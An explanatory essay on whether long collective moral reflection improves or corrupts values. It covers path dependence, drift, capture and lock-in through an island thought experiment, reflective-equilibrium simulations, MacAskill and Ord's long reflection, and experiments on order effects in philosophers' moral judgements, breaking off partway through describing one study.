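# How Prolonged Reflection Can Change Values: Path Dependence, Drift, Corruption and Safeguards

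## What it means for reflection to go wrong

Several philosophers have proposed that humanity should think for a long time, perhaps for centuries, about what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. *Values* here are whatever a person or group cares about for its own sake, and *reflection* is any process of learning, arguing, imagining or experimenting by which people revise them. The proposal relies on the hope that reflection improves values. It might also make them worse, because it changes the people who do it, and those changed people then judge the result.

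Suppose ten thousand people settle on an island, safe from war and hunger, and agree to spend 500 years working out how people ought to live before they do anything irreversible. The founders write down that the love between parents and their own children is one of the best things in life. Twenty generations later, their descendants report that they have abolished the family. Rotating carers bring up every child, no adult knows which children are theirs, and the islanders regard a special love for one's own child roughly as people elsewhere regard racism. The founders would find this repellent. Did the islanders learn something about how to live, or did their reflection go wrong?

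The founders' disgust does not settle whether the islanders have grown or gone astray, because we should expect roughly that reaction in either case. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone, but most of them would still recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. He expects that even a very good future would contain something that horrifies people now.

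The islanders' contentment does not settle the question either. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Will MacAskill*, the philosopher William MacAskill remarked that if the Nazis had won the war, people today would be congratulating themselves on the moral progress that followed.

### The long reflection

MacAskill described what he calls the *long reflection* in two 2018 interviews, and Toby Ord discussed it more fully in his book *The Precipice* (2020). *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the main passages. In MacAskill's version, humanity first reduces the risk of extinction to almost nothing. Then perhaps 10 billion people spend 10,000 years (or a million, as he suggested in the other interview) debating what is of value, and in the meantime nobody settles the stars or commits civilisation to one particular form. He compares this, given a future of billions of years,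 to a person taking a few minutes to think before choosing a career.

Ord's more modest guess is that the long reflection would take centuries or more. Ordinary life would carry on, and he compares the period to the Renaissance, whose intellectual projects ran across many fields and several centuries. People would not have to finish reflecting, but they would need enough confidence in the broad shape of their aim before each step that might be irreversible. When an interviewer asked whether this might end up looking like politics, Ord agreed that present political discourse falls far short of what he has in mind, which is a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years. MacAskill has since made the idea part of a broader one. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) uses "viatopia" for any intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, and treats the long reflection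 as one proposal for what such a state would look like.

### Two pictures of reflecting well

MacAskill says he does not want to commit the long reflection to a single moral method. But anyone who claims that it could go wrong needs some idea of what going right would involve, and two accounts recur.

John Rawls introduced *reflective equilibrium* in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). As Brophy (2025) explains it in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, a person starts from considered judgements, the moral verdicts that remain after discarding those made in haste, under duress or from self-interest. The person then looks for principles that account for these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, either may be revised. For instance, majority rule looks like a sound principle of justice, but it can conflict with the judgement that no majority may override a person's freedom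 of conscience, so Rawls revises the principle. Norman Daniels (1979) called this the narrow version. His wide version adds background theories, such as theories of the person and of society, which need support largely independent of the moral judgements they test. Otherwise, the judgements, principles and theories could all be prejudices that support one another.

The islanders' founders believed that parents may favour their own children. Suppose they also believed that no child should start life with advantages it did nothing to earn. An islander could use this method to resolve the conflict, either by qualifying the principle or by giving up the judgement, and a well-supported theory of how infants form attachments might help decide which. Critics object that several incompatible sets of beliefs could pass the test. Defenders reply that one can still compare them for scope, simplicity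 and fit with the evidence, as scientists compare theories.

Equilibrium is a fit among the judgements people hold at a given time, and those judgements can change over 500 years. The founders in year 0 and the islanders in year 500 could disagree while both being in perfect equilibrium, and equilibrium alone would give an outsider no reason to side with either.

Yudkowsky's picture, *coherent extrapolated volition*, is closer to a forecast than to a debate. He was asking what goal to give a superintelligent AI, and he answered that it should work out what humanity would want under improved conditions and start from there. He explains the conditions mostly through a man called Fred:

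- Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so if he *knew more* he would ask for B.
- If he *thought faster*, he would see simpler ways to get what he wants.
- Fred plans to kill Steve and says it is to protect other people. The real motive is hatred, which Fred himself thinks is never a reason to kill. If he were *more the person he wished he were*, he would drop the plan.
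- People should also have *grown up farther together*, because someone who makes every decision alone in a padded cell misses the social influences that make people kinder.

The AI acts where people's improved wishes agree and leaves the options open where they differ. Those wishes also determine how the improving is done, so a desire counts only if the person who has it would want it to count.

Yudkowsky uses *distance* to mean, roughly, how far such a forecast strays from the person it starts with. Distance is short if the person would readily agree with the result once it was explained, medium if agreement would take long education and argument, and long if the person would find the result incomprehensible. The island's report might lie at any of these distances from its founders. He first proposed that remote future selves should have a strong power to say "don't" and a weak power to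 say "do this". For example, if very distant descendants seem likely to prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now follow, that is a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill the world with them. Two days later he made the rule optional because he worried that it would make his first design too hard to correct.

A forecast, if anyone could make one, would let the founders see where reflection leads before it turns them into people who approve of the result. Participants in the long reflection actually go through every step, so their values may change before they see where it leads.

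### Path dependence, drift, corruption and capture

An outcome is *path dependent* if it depends on the order or the accidents of the process, and not only on the starting values and the total evidence. Suppose the islanders debate inheritance before they debate the family. They abolish inheritance because it gives some children unearned advantages. When they get to the family a generation later, they follow that precedent and reject parental favouritism for the same reason. Had they begun with the family, they might have concluded that parents' devotion is a great good, and then kept inheritance as one expression of it. In both histories, the islanders start with the same values and have heard the same arguments by the end. Path dependence is a claim about how possible histories compare, so nobody could establish it from a record of the actual history alone.

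*Value drift* is cumulative change in values that no reason or decision directs. Suppose that work on the island takes parents away from home a little more in each generation, and that each generation treats whatever it grew up with as normal. By year 500 the special bond has gone, and the archive contains no debate about the change because none took place.

To call a change *corruption* is to judge that it doesn't count as growth, whatever caused it. Anyone who makes that judgment needs to say whether they are judging by the founders' standards, the islanders', or a moral truth independent of both. Some cases are easy. In year 210, the head of the nurseries forges a study that appears to show that children do badly with their own parents, and the islanders believe it and abolish the family. Both the founders and the islanders would reject that decision if they knew the study was forged.

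*Capture* occurs when ideas take over reflection and also block their own correction. Suppose people on the island come to believe that any doubt about common upbringing is a symptom of a possessive illness, and the assembly excludes anyone who expresses such doubt. Even a good case for the family would then make no difference, because anyone who made it would be disqualified.

These often occur together, but they need not. The inheritance story may be path dependence without corruption, if the founders would have accepted either result as a reasonable development of their own views. Yudkowsky takes roughly this attitude to his own proposal. He allows that it might end in any of several self-consistent results, each best by its own criterion, and that a science fiction novel or a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might determine which. He does not mind, as long as people end up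 somewhere nice to live. But since each result is best by its own criterion, some other standard is needed to tell which ones are nice.

The forged study is an example of corruption without drift, because the islanders changed their minds at one identifiable moment, after a debate and for reasons they could state.

Drift can also improve values. Suppose the founders professed the equal worth of all people but despised the shipwrecked foreigners who sometimes washed up. Over two centuries, the islanders and the foreigners share kitchens and intermarry, and the islanders gradually lose their contempt without anyone arguing them out of it. By the founders' own principle, the islanders have become better people, more or less by luck.

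On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to MacAskill that if moral progress is a random walk and present values are a lucky draw, another thousand years of reflection might just carry people back towards the average. MacAskill replied that moral progress is not a random walk in general, because what the best arguments support is one of the forces acting on people's beliefs, though he thinks it is a weak one. He sees the long reflection as a way of letting that weak force guide people before anyone does something drastic. His reply answers Patel only if society can hold off the stronger forces for the whole period, which wanting to reflect does not by itself ensure.

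### Lock-in

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) uses a definition of *lock-in* from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. An event locks in some feature of the world if the feature's long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards.

In discussing lock-in, MacAskill is concerned with a drop in uncertainty, after which society can still keep changing. Defining lock-in as a state that society cannot leave would miss rulers who could change their minds but never will. Defining it as a state that persists could miss a society permanently confined to a cycle of boom and bust. It could also miss a contest between two great powers that settles a great deal, even though the winner then governs in ever-changing ways.

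By his own account, this makes lock-in a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp line between the two. Path dependence can still occur without lock-in. The precedent on inheritance might tip the islanders' debate about the family, and some other accident might tip it back fifty years later. Drift isn't lock-in either, since values that have drifted one way can keep drifting. Capture is closer to lock-in because it blocks correction, but a captured island might still recover if a ship arrived with people who had never heard of the possessive illness.

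Lock-in also doesn't necessarily mean that reflection went wrong. A special case of the same definition is *global value lock-in*, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely ever to adopt others. This would describe a long reflection that ended in permanent capture, but also one in which humanity found the right answer for good reasons and stayed with it.

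The usual precautions do not address this problem. MacAskill wants to lock in as little as possible while people reflect. Ord suggests minimising lock-in as a guiding principle, perhaps by delaying choices that would rule out many others or by requiring a large supermajority for them. These rules limit what people do to the world, so the islanders could follow all of them while the range of values they were still able to take seriously shrank decade by decade.

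### What would count as a mistake

According to *moral realism*, some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. If so, there is a fact about whether special love for one's own child is good or a prejudice, and the islanders made a mistake if they missed it. We can then judge a way of reflecting by how well it tracks the moral truth, and corruption is change under influences that lead people away from that truth. Path dependence becomes a warning sign, because if debating in two different orders leads to contradictory conclusions, at least one of them is false. Path dependence might also be a sign that realism is wrong. In one of the 2018 interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill said that if extremely well-informed people with vast amounts of time failed to converge, he would become more suspicious of the idea that there is a fact of the matter.

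If moral realism is true, the mistake is easy to define but still hard to spot, because the islanders' only way to find moral truths is the reflection whose reliability is in question.

*Idealising subjectivism* explains value without appeal to an independent fact. It holds that something is valuable for its own sake, relative to a particular agent, if and only if the agent would have the relevant evaluative attitudes towards it after some idealisation procedure, and that it is valuable *because* the agent would have them. Evaluative attitudes are things like judgements, desires and commitments. An *idealisation procedure* is a specified way of improving someone's knowledge or thinking, for example by supplying all the relevant facts. The "because" separates this view from realism, since a realist can agree that a fully informed founder would value what is good, but would explain this by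 saying that a fully informed person would notice that it is good. The subjectivist holds that the improved founder's attitudes make it good. Yudkowsky similarly writes that he can only take the reply he would give under his improved conditions and call that the right answer.

On the subjectivist view, a mistake is a gap between what people value and what their suitably improved selves would value. The forged study causes no difficulty, because an improved islander would know about the forgery. A harder case is an islander who spends a year as a carer in the common nursery and comes out convinced that loving one child above the rest is a vice. Nobody lied to her, and she cannot point to any new fact that changed her mind. The year may have helped her see something she had missed, or it may have worn away a capacity she used to have. A realist can say that the answer depends at least partly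 on whether her new conviction is true. A subjectivist cannot appeal to an independent truth, because the idealising procedure determines the right answer. Whether the year corrupted her then depends on whether a proper idealisation would include such a year, which is the point in dispute.

Some seemingly innocent improvements raise the same difficulty. MacAskill says a greater ability to empathise seems good on almost any moral view. But greater empathy can change what a person cares about as well as what they know, and an islander who thinks justice requires dispassionate judgment could fairly complain that the procedure was biased from the start. Critics add that different procedures may produce different improved selves, and that asking the improved self to choose the procedure is circular.

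It is also unclear whose improved self counts. Value on this view is relative to an agent, and there are at least two candidates on the island, the founders and the people of year 500. Improved founders might still love their own children best, while improved later islanders might not. The end of the family would then be a loss relative to the founders but not to the later islanders, and the theory has no third standpoint for deciding which group is right.

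## Path dependence: whether reflection has one destination

The disagreement between the founders and the islanders of year 500 would matter less if both groups, given enough time and information, would end up with the same values. Reflection could lead to different values each time, even if it always settles down eventually. So the fact that a society's values change less and less as it reflects, until new arguments hardly move anyone, does not show that the two groups would end up agreeing.

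### Settling without converging

The Pólya urn is a simple mathematical example of path dependence. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, so red is twice as likely as blue to come up next.

In every run, the share of red approaches a fixed number over time. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, another draw changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But the number it approaches varies from run to run. The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the chance of two blues is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. More generally, after *n* draws, each possible number of reds from 0 to *n* has probability 1/(*n* + 1). The long-run share of red is therefore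 uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a run is as likely to end up between 90% and 100% red as between 45% and 55%. Early draws matter most, and if the first ball is red, red has a 3/4 chance of ending up in the majority.

If each ball instead goes back with a ball of the *opposite* colour, blue becomes more likely to gain whenever red gets ahead, and the share of red approaches one half in every run. In the first urn the share also settles, but at a value that differs from run to run. Someone who saw only that the share of red had levelled off near one half in a single run couldn't tell which urn they were watching.

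Reflection might work like a Pólya urn, in which each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. The mix of colours settles over time, but where it settles depends heavily on the early draws. Suppose a young woman happens to read a good defence of the family. She looks for more books like it and makes friends who enjoyed them too, and they recommend others. Her views become steadier each year, and she may take this as a sign that she is getting closer to the truth. The urn model leaves out reasons, since nothing in it corresponds to one argument being better than another. Someone who expects convergence thinks that good arguments bring back people who have strayed, as adding a ball of the opposite colour after each draw would pull the mix back towards even.

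Reflection might also never settle. A 2013 forum comment, *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, raises the possibility that a person keeps moving chaotically among several positions as they revisit arguments.

### When order decides

In the Pólya urn, the share of each colour depends only on how many balls of each colour have been drawn, so two runs with 60 reds and 40 blues reach the same share whatever the order. In moral reasoning, order can matter too, as when the islanders' view of the family depended on whether they had debated inheritance first.

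Philosophers often discuss a pair of cases about a runaway trolley that is going to kill five people. In one, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Many people find all three of these claims plausible:

- Diverting the trolley is permissible.
- Pushing the man is wrong.
- There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

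At most two of the three claims can be true. Suppose a reasoner considers them one at a time and accepts each claim unless it contradicts those she has already accepted. She accepts the first two she meets and rejects the last. The six possible orders lead to three different endpoints.

| Claim she meets last | Number of orders | Where she ends up |
|---|---|---|
| The cases do not differ | 2 | She may divert but not push, and the cases must differ somehow |
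| Pushing is wrong | 2 | She may divert, and she may also push |
| Diverting is permissible | 2 | She may do neither |

Each endpoint is consistent. It is also stable, because someone who hears the rejected claim again will reject it for the same reason. So three people could hear the same three claims and follow the same rule, yet one would push the man and another would let five people die rather than touch the switch.

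This is a crude way to reason. A more careful person would ask which of the three claims she has least reason to believe. If the order didn't affect her confidence in each claim, she would drop the same one every time, and the path dependence would disappear. But it would come back if claims felt more certain the longer she held them, or if she had built other beliefs on them in the meantime. We would need experiments to find out whether people actually reason like this.

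### Formal models of reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium allows people to revise anything, but the usual descriptions don't specify what to revise when a principle and a judgement conflict. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) specifies this with a model that a computer can run.

In the model, a topic is a fixed pool of sentences and their negations, together with the valid arguments that connect them. A person has a set of commitments *C*, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory *T*, which is a set of principles from the same pool. The model scores each combination on three things:

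- *account*, or how well the implications of the theory match the commitments;
- *systematicity*, or how much the theory implies relative to the number of its principles;
- *faithfulness*, or how well the current commitments respect the initial ones, *C*₀.

The total score is a weighted sum, where the weights α add up to 1:

$Z(C, T \mid C_0) = \alpha_A A(C, T) + \alpha_S S(T) + \alpha_F F(C \mid C_0)$

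The simulated person holds their commitments fixed and adopts the theory that gives the highest score, then holds the theory fixed and adopts the commitments that give the highest score. They repeat these two steps until neither changes anything. Every simulated person eventually reaches this point, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments.

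*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) uses the model to test whether they also converge. In its trolley example, a person starts with three beliefs: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters, a bystander may divert a trolley away from five people even though it will kill one, and a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. One available principle says that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing one. It implies the first and third beliefs but contradicts the second. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the person adopts the principle and concludes that the bystander must not divert the trolley.

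For the main simulations, Freivogel used seven abstract sentences and generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about them. He gave each set two random starting points, 26,000 in total. He counted only *full* equilibria, which have the highest achievable score and a theory that implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. About half of the starting points (13,621) led to at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 77% led to exactly one. The others could lead to several because the model breaks ties at random, and this is its only source of path dependence. In 2,444 pairs, both starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium, and the two equilibria were identical in 648 of those pairs (27%).

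The reasoners did move closer together on average. Only 7% of the pairs of starting positions were compatible, meaning they could be combined without contradiction, compared with 31% of the pairs of equilibria they led to.

In another set of simulations, Freivogel tried all 2,186 possible starting positions for each of 30 sets of arguments. In the median case, 870 of them reached a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different ones. He concludes that reflective equilibrium supports pluralism without making every position acceptable. That seems right about whole sets of beliefs, since reflection ruled out most combinations. But for all 30 sets of arguments, each of the seven sentences was accepted in some equilibrium and denied in another, so reflection didn't produce agreement on any of them.

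Convergence also depends on the weights. When Freivogel raised the weight on systematicity to 0.55, 34% of the pairs reached the same equilibrium, and the median number of different equilibria fell to 16. When he gave systematicity only 0.10 and faithfulness 0.44, the figures were 15% and 55. So people who value simple theories should expect to converge more than people who hold on to their initial convictions, and people disagree about which of these matters more.

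It is unclear how far these numbers apply to real people. Both reasoners in a pair accept the same arguments and weigh the three desiderata in the same way, whereas real people can disagree about both. Real topics are also much larger than seven sentences. On the other hand, random starting points probably differ more than most people's moral views do, and the simulated reasoners never talk to each other. Freivogel suggests that people who reached very different equilibria would have reason to doubt that they were really in equilibrium, and might then revise their views further. His model does not settle whether this would bring them together or drive them apart. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, a later report comparing the original model with three variants, recommends choosing among them according to the context.

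Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a separate model to study when a whole community would reach a shared equilibrium. Every agent was guaranteed to reach its own equilibrium, and they placed many constraints on how agents could deliberate, but the community still had surprising difficulty converging on a small number of equilibria. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, they trace this difficulty to the details of how agents bring principles and cases into line, and argue that it can arise even if everyone starts from the same place.

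### Whether idealisation can pick out one answer

Anyone using these models as a guide has to choose the weights. A realist can at least say that one choice is better than another if it leads people to the moral truth more often. An idealising subjectivist has no independent truth to appeal to. They also can't check that an idealisation procedure leaves people's values unchanged, because the brain holds no explicit record of those values. People have a tangle of judgements, desires and habits, which the procedure is supposed to turn into something definite.

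This leads to an argument that no procedure has the authority that idealising subjectivists need:

1. Full information does not determine what a person would value, so the procedure has to include more than full information.
2. If the person's actual attitudes decide what else it includes, then those attitudes can't be mistaken.
3. If the person's idealised attitudes decide, then the account is circular.
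4. If the procedure only has to win the approval of the people it produces, then far too many procedures qualify.
5. So no procedure has special authority, unless all the reasonable ones happen to lead to the same values.

A thought experiment about a man called Joe supports the first premise. Joe's brain grows to the size of a galaxy, because taking in all the relevant facts would require an enormous mind. The resulting "galaxy Joe" shows his ideal world to the original Joe. In it, light bounces in elaborate patterns between microscopic mirrored machines. The original Joe doesn't have the concepts to understand what is good about this. Galaxy Joe says that it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. The original Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake.

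Joe knows that he would agree if he went through the same enlargement, but he can't tell from this whether the enlargement would help him see something valuable or replace him with a stranger. There might also be many possible galaxy Joes, who learned the same facts in different orders and want different things. Joe also has some conflicts that facts can't settle. If he cares about both loyalty and fairness for their own sake, he could know everything that will happen if he favours a friend, including how much of each he would be giving up, and still not know which matters more.

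Two philosophers raised related problems in the 1990s for the theory that what is good for a person is whatever they would want for themselves if they were fully informed. David Sobel (1994) questioned whether one mind could hold all the information the theory requires. To know what some lives are like, a person may have to live them, and part of what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community is never having tried anything else. Someone who has tried everything can't know that life from the inside. A person might instead live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next, but she would then have to recover all the memories at once to compare them, and the shock might leave her a poor judge. Connie Rosati (1995) pointed out that what people are able to appreciate depends on their personalities. Taking in every possible life might therefore turn someone into a very different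 person, and it isn't clear why the original person should defer to her.

The second premise concerns people who use their current standards to choose a procedure. Suppose one of the island's founders thinks that good reflection gives a lot of weight to simple principles. She then works out that this way of reflecting would lead her to give up the special love between parents and children. She might accept the result, or she might reasonably take it as a sign that she had overrated simplicity. But if her current views about method define what is right, she can't have overrated it. It is also unclear why her views about method should overrule everything else she cares about, or what she should do if she is torn between several methods. Some people would also choose methods that end inquiry early and leave them permanently deceived.

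We can't dismiss this problem by saying that people like this wouldn't choose those methods if they thought about it properly, because the procedure was supposed to settle what counts as thinking about it properly. That would be like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on one, using the best voting system.

One could try to break the circle by requiring only *self-ratification*, which means that people who hold the values a process produces approve of the process. This requirement is very easy to meet. Someone who brainwashed people into caring only about paperclips could also make them grateful for the change, and readers whom a novel converted to egoism might be just as glad they had read it. An island assembly that expelled everyone who doubted common upbringing would later approve of the expulsions. So the islanders' endorsement of their own 500 years of reflection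 is weak evidence that it went well.

Adding more checks doesn't help much. If we say that Joe's values are whatever ten copies of him would agree on after a thousand years of thought, a hundred copies or a million years would seem better still, and the longer process could always overturn the shorter one's result. This makes it hard to claim that one particular process *defines* what is valuable for him. In practice, Joe has to stop somewhere, and he can sensibly defer to any process that seems wiser than he is now.

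### Living with several destinations

The argument doesn't show that different procedures would lead to different values. Perhaps all the reasonable ones would lead to the same values once people had enough time, knowledge and opportunity to check their reasoning, so it wouldn't matter which one Joe chose. This is a prediction about what minds would do, and the argument's conclusion explicitly allows for it. Defenders of the prediction still need to say which procedures count as reasonable, since brainwashing plainly doesn't lead to the same values as every other procedure.

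Someone who doubts that prediction might tolerate some indeterminacy. Some people are bald even though no exact number of hairs separates them from everyone else, and there might be things Joe ought to value even though his idealised selves disagree about the details. This is less reassuring the larger the disagreement is. The founders could accept that some reflective paths lead to slightly larger families than others, but they could hardly accept that half of the paths lead to the abolition of the family.

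Joe's idealised selves may also agree on some things. It seems unlikely that any plausible idealised version of Joe would want to spend his life eating bricks or fill the universe with helium. If none would, doing either would be a mistake for Joe, even if his idealised selves disagree about everything else. Joe might also prefer a world chosen by any of them to the one he would create today without further thought.

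Freivogel's simulations suggest that looking for common ground among the possible endpoints of reflection works better for one person than for a population. Across all starting points, for every sentence, some equilibria accepted it and others denied it. But of 30,879 simulations that each began from one starting point, only 8 produced this complete disagreement. In the rest, a single reasoner could find at least one claim on which their possible endpoints didn't contradict each other. Yudkowsky's proposal applies the same idea to humanity as a whole, since his AI would act only where people's improved wishes agreed. If people's starting points differ enough, it may have little to act on.

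### The prospects for humanity

Writers who doubt moral realism often talk about the "correct" moral view anyway. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that they can take this view to be the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. A person then has one correct view only if their reflection has one destination, and humanity shares one only if everyone's reflection has the same destination.

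MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that, even under fairly good conditions, it is unlikely that most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and also be motivated to bring it about.

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't find it very reassuring that people today agree about a good deal. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different ultimate values can all want more of them. The agreement may break down once everyone has plenty and technology lets them pursue their ultimate values more precisely. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might then aim for undifferentiated bliss, in which people have hardly any preferences left to satisfy. That would seem a poor life to someone who thinks satisfying preferences is what matters. People also have practical reasons to conform. In 1890, under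 heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Besides, people have not reflected very much yet. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles.

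Whether people's values drift apart during reflection depends on whether anything draws them together. If two people start at the same point on a line and each takes 10,000 steps forwards or backwards at random, they will typically end up about 141 steps apart, and the gap will keep growing if they continue. If something also moves each of them 1% of the way towards the same fixed point before every step, the typical gap levels off at about 10 steps, however long they walk. So if good arguments exert even a weak pull, they could greatly limit how far people diverge over a long reflection. The remaining gap could still matter, though. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best futures are such a narrow target that people with broadly similar values could each regard the other's ideal future as a waste of most of what was possible.

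If moral realism is true, people would have something to converge on, and Forethought's essay treats convergence as more likely in that case. But the true morality might strike almost everyone as alien. If moral beliefs motivate people by their nature, some people may avoid learning truths that would require large sacrifices. If they don't, people may accept the truth without changing their behavior, as many already do when they conclude they should give more to charity.

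Without moral realism, the main obstacle to convergence is the number of details that reflection would have to settle. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. They must still agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it, and which kinds of brain or machine produce those experiences most efficiently. A shared human nature probably doesn't settle questions this specific. People would also have to reflect in compatible ways, such as giving similar weight to intuition and simplicity and being willing to move similarly far from their starting points.

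Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. This could correct many factual mistakes and errors in reasoning, which may cause much of today's moral disagreement. Disagreements that come from people's starting points or from how they choose to reflect might remain. People might also ignore the results. For example, someone buying a birthday present for their partner would probably still buy it even if they suspected that, after countless years of thought, they would no longer see any justification for putting their partner's interests above a stranger's.

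The essay is more hopeful about partial convergence combined with trade. For example, most people might want a pleasant and fairly conventional utopia, while a minority wants to create as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade works less well between groups that both want unlimited resources for incompatible purposes. It could also go very badly if some groups threatened to create things that others find terrible in order to extract concessions. And a minority with good values can't trade if a few people have taken all the power. Considerations like these still made MacAskill more optimistic. He used to expect the future, if humanity survives, to achieve less than 1% of its potential value, and he now expects 5–10%.

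### Betting on convergence

Even people who think convergence is unlikely might have reason to act as if it will happen. Forethought distinguishes three scenarios: hardly anyone converges even under good conditions; humans converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs; or many humans, aliens and AIs all converge. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the human-only scenario less plausible than people usually assume. If shared human preferences are too vague to settle the details, whatever did settle them would probably be a feature of the world, such as the strength of the arguments, that would influence other minds too.

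Of the remaining two, they recommend acting mostly on the assumption of broad convergence, because the future is likely to be much better in that case, so a small proportional improvement is worth more. They also give a more debatable reason, that a person might simply care more about what happens if there is convergence, as MacAskill says he does.

An individual might make a similar bet about their own values. If good reflection has one destination, people who cling to their current convictions risk missing it. If it has many, all are equally legitimate, and people lose nothing by following whichever path they take. So it seems that everyone should keep an open mind and defer to reflection.

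Anyone who already has firm convictions has something to lose if reflection has many possible endpoints. Suppose a woman has thought for years about animal suffering, has heard the main arguments on each side, and is convinced that it matters a great deal. She then begins an open-ended process of reflection. At some of its possible endpoints she no longer cares about animals, perhaps because of the order in which she read certain books. An outside observer might regard all the endpoints as equally legitimate, but she has no reason to, because some of them abandon what she thinks is most important. If reflection did converge, its result would matter to her because it is what she is drawn to when she thinks as well as she can. Her present conviction already matters to her for the same kind of reason.

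So the bet makes most sense for people whose values are unsettled, and it becomes riskier the more settled they are. The woman could compromise by holding her concern for animals fixed and reflecting openly about everything else. The island's founders could do the same with the love between parents and children. But a founder who believed that some people are natural slaves could protect that conviction in the same way, and be just as sure that it was worth protecting.

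## Order effects and rationalisation in individual moral thinking

Someone convinced that animal suffering matters might be less sure if she learned that hearing the same arguments in a different order would have left her indifferent. Nobody can rerun her life to find out, but researchers can ask many people the same few moral questions in different orders and compare their answers.

### Order effects among philosophers

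In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside academia. In one pair of cases, taken from the trolley problem, a bystander either flips a switch to divert the trolley (*Switch*) or pushes a man into its path (*Push*). Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. According to Schwitzgebel (2015), 73% of the philosophers rated the two actions the same when they saw *Push* first, compared with 54% when they saw *Switch* first.

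Most of the change is in how people rate Switch. They usually say that pushing the man is wrong, whichever case comes first. When Push comes first, many go on to condemn flipping the switch as well. People who start with Switch often approve of it, then decide that Push is different. This pattern is close to the crude rule of accepting each new claim unless it conflicts with those already accepted.

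Other cases contrasted doing harm with failing to prevent it, such as snatching a life vest from a drowning person and not offering one's own. The *moral luck* cases compared people who behave identically but with different results, such as two drunk drivers, only one of whom kills somebody. Order had little effect on these comparisons. In two of them, the share of people who rated the lucky and the unlucky the same changed by 8 and 4 percentage points.

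Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, collected these results with those of other studies. The table gives the percentage of each group in the 2012 experiment who agreed with each of four claims, under two orders. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Claim | Orders compared | Non-academics | Other academics | Philosophers | Philosophy PhDs working in ethics |
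|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a life vest and not giving one are morally equal | Taking first / not giving first | 44 / 33 | 42 / 23 | 38 / 25 | 38 / 17 |
| Taking oxygen and not giving it are morally equal | Taking first / not giving first | 21 / 37 | 18 / 34 | 17 / 29 | 20 / 29* |
| People who do the same thing with different results by chance should receive different punishments | Good luck first / bad luck first | 20 / 20* | 18 / 18* | 29 / 45 | 38 / 38* |
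| Killing one as a means to saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect | Switch-type cases first / Push-type cases first | 46 / 53 | 51 / 55* | 62 / 46 | 59 / 40* |

On the vest and the oxygen, order moved the philosophers about as much as everyone else, although the two cases shifted in opposite directions.

The last claim is the *doctrine of double effect*, which philosophers often use to explain why someone may flip the switch but not push the man. Participants considered it at the end of the questionnaire, after seeing every case. The philosophers who had seen Switch first had more often rated the two cases differently, and they were also more likely to endorse the doctrine, which would justify that difference.

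Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports an even larger gap. When the trolley and moral-luck cases both came in the order that encourages people to treat the members of a pair differently, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 28% when both came in the opposite order. Among those with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. But he and Cushman had not predicted that cases about luck would affect endorsement of a principle about killing, so the size of the gap probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

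### When people stop to think

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to make the effect go away. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch and one other case, which was Push for half of them and *Drop* for the rest. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor and drops a man into the trolley's path.

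Half of the participants were also asked to reflect by considering arguments for and against their first reaction, variants of the case, and other ways of describing it. They then had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the other participants, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49 for the others.

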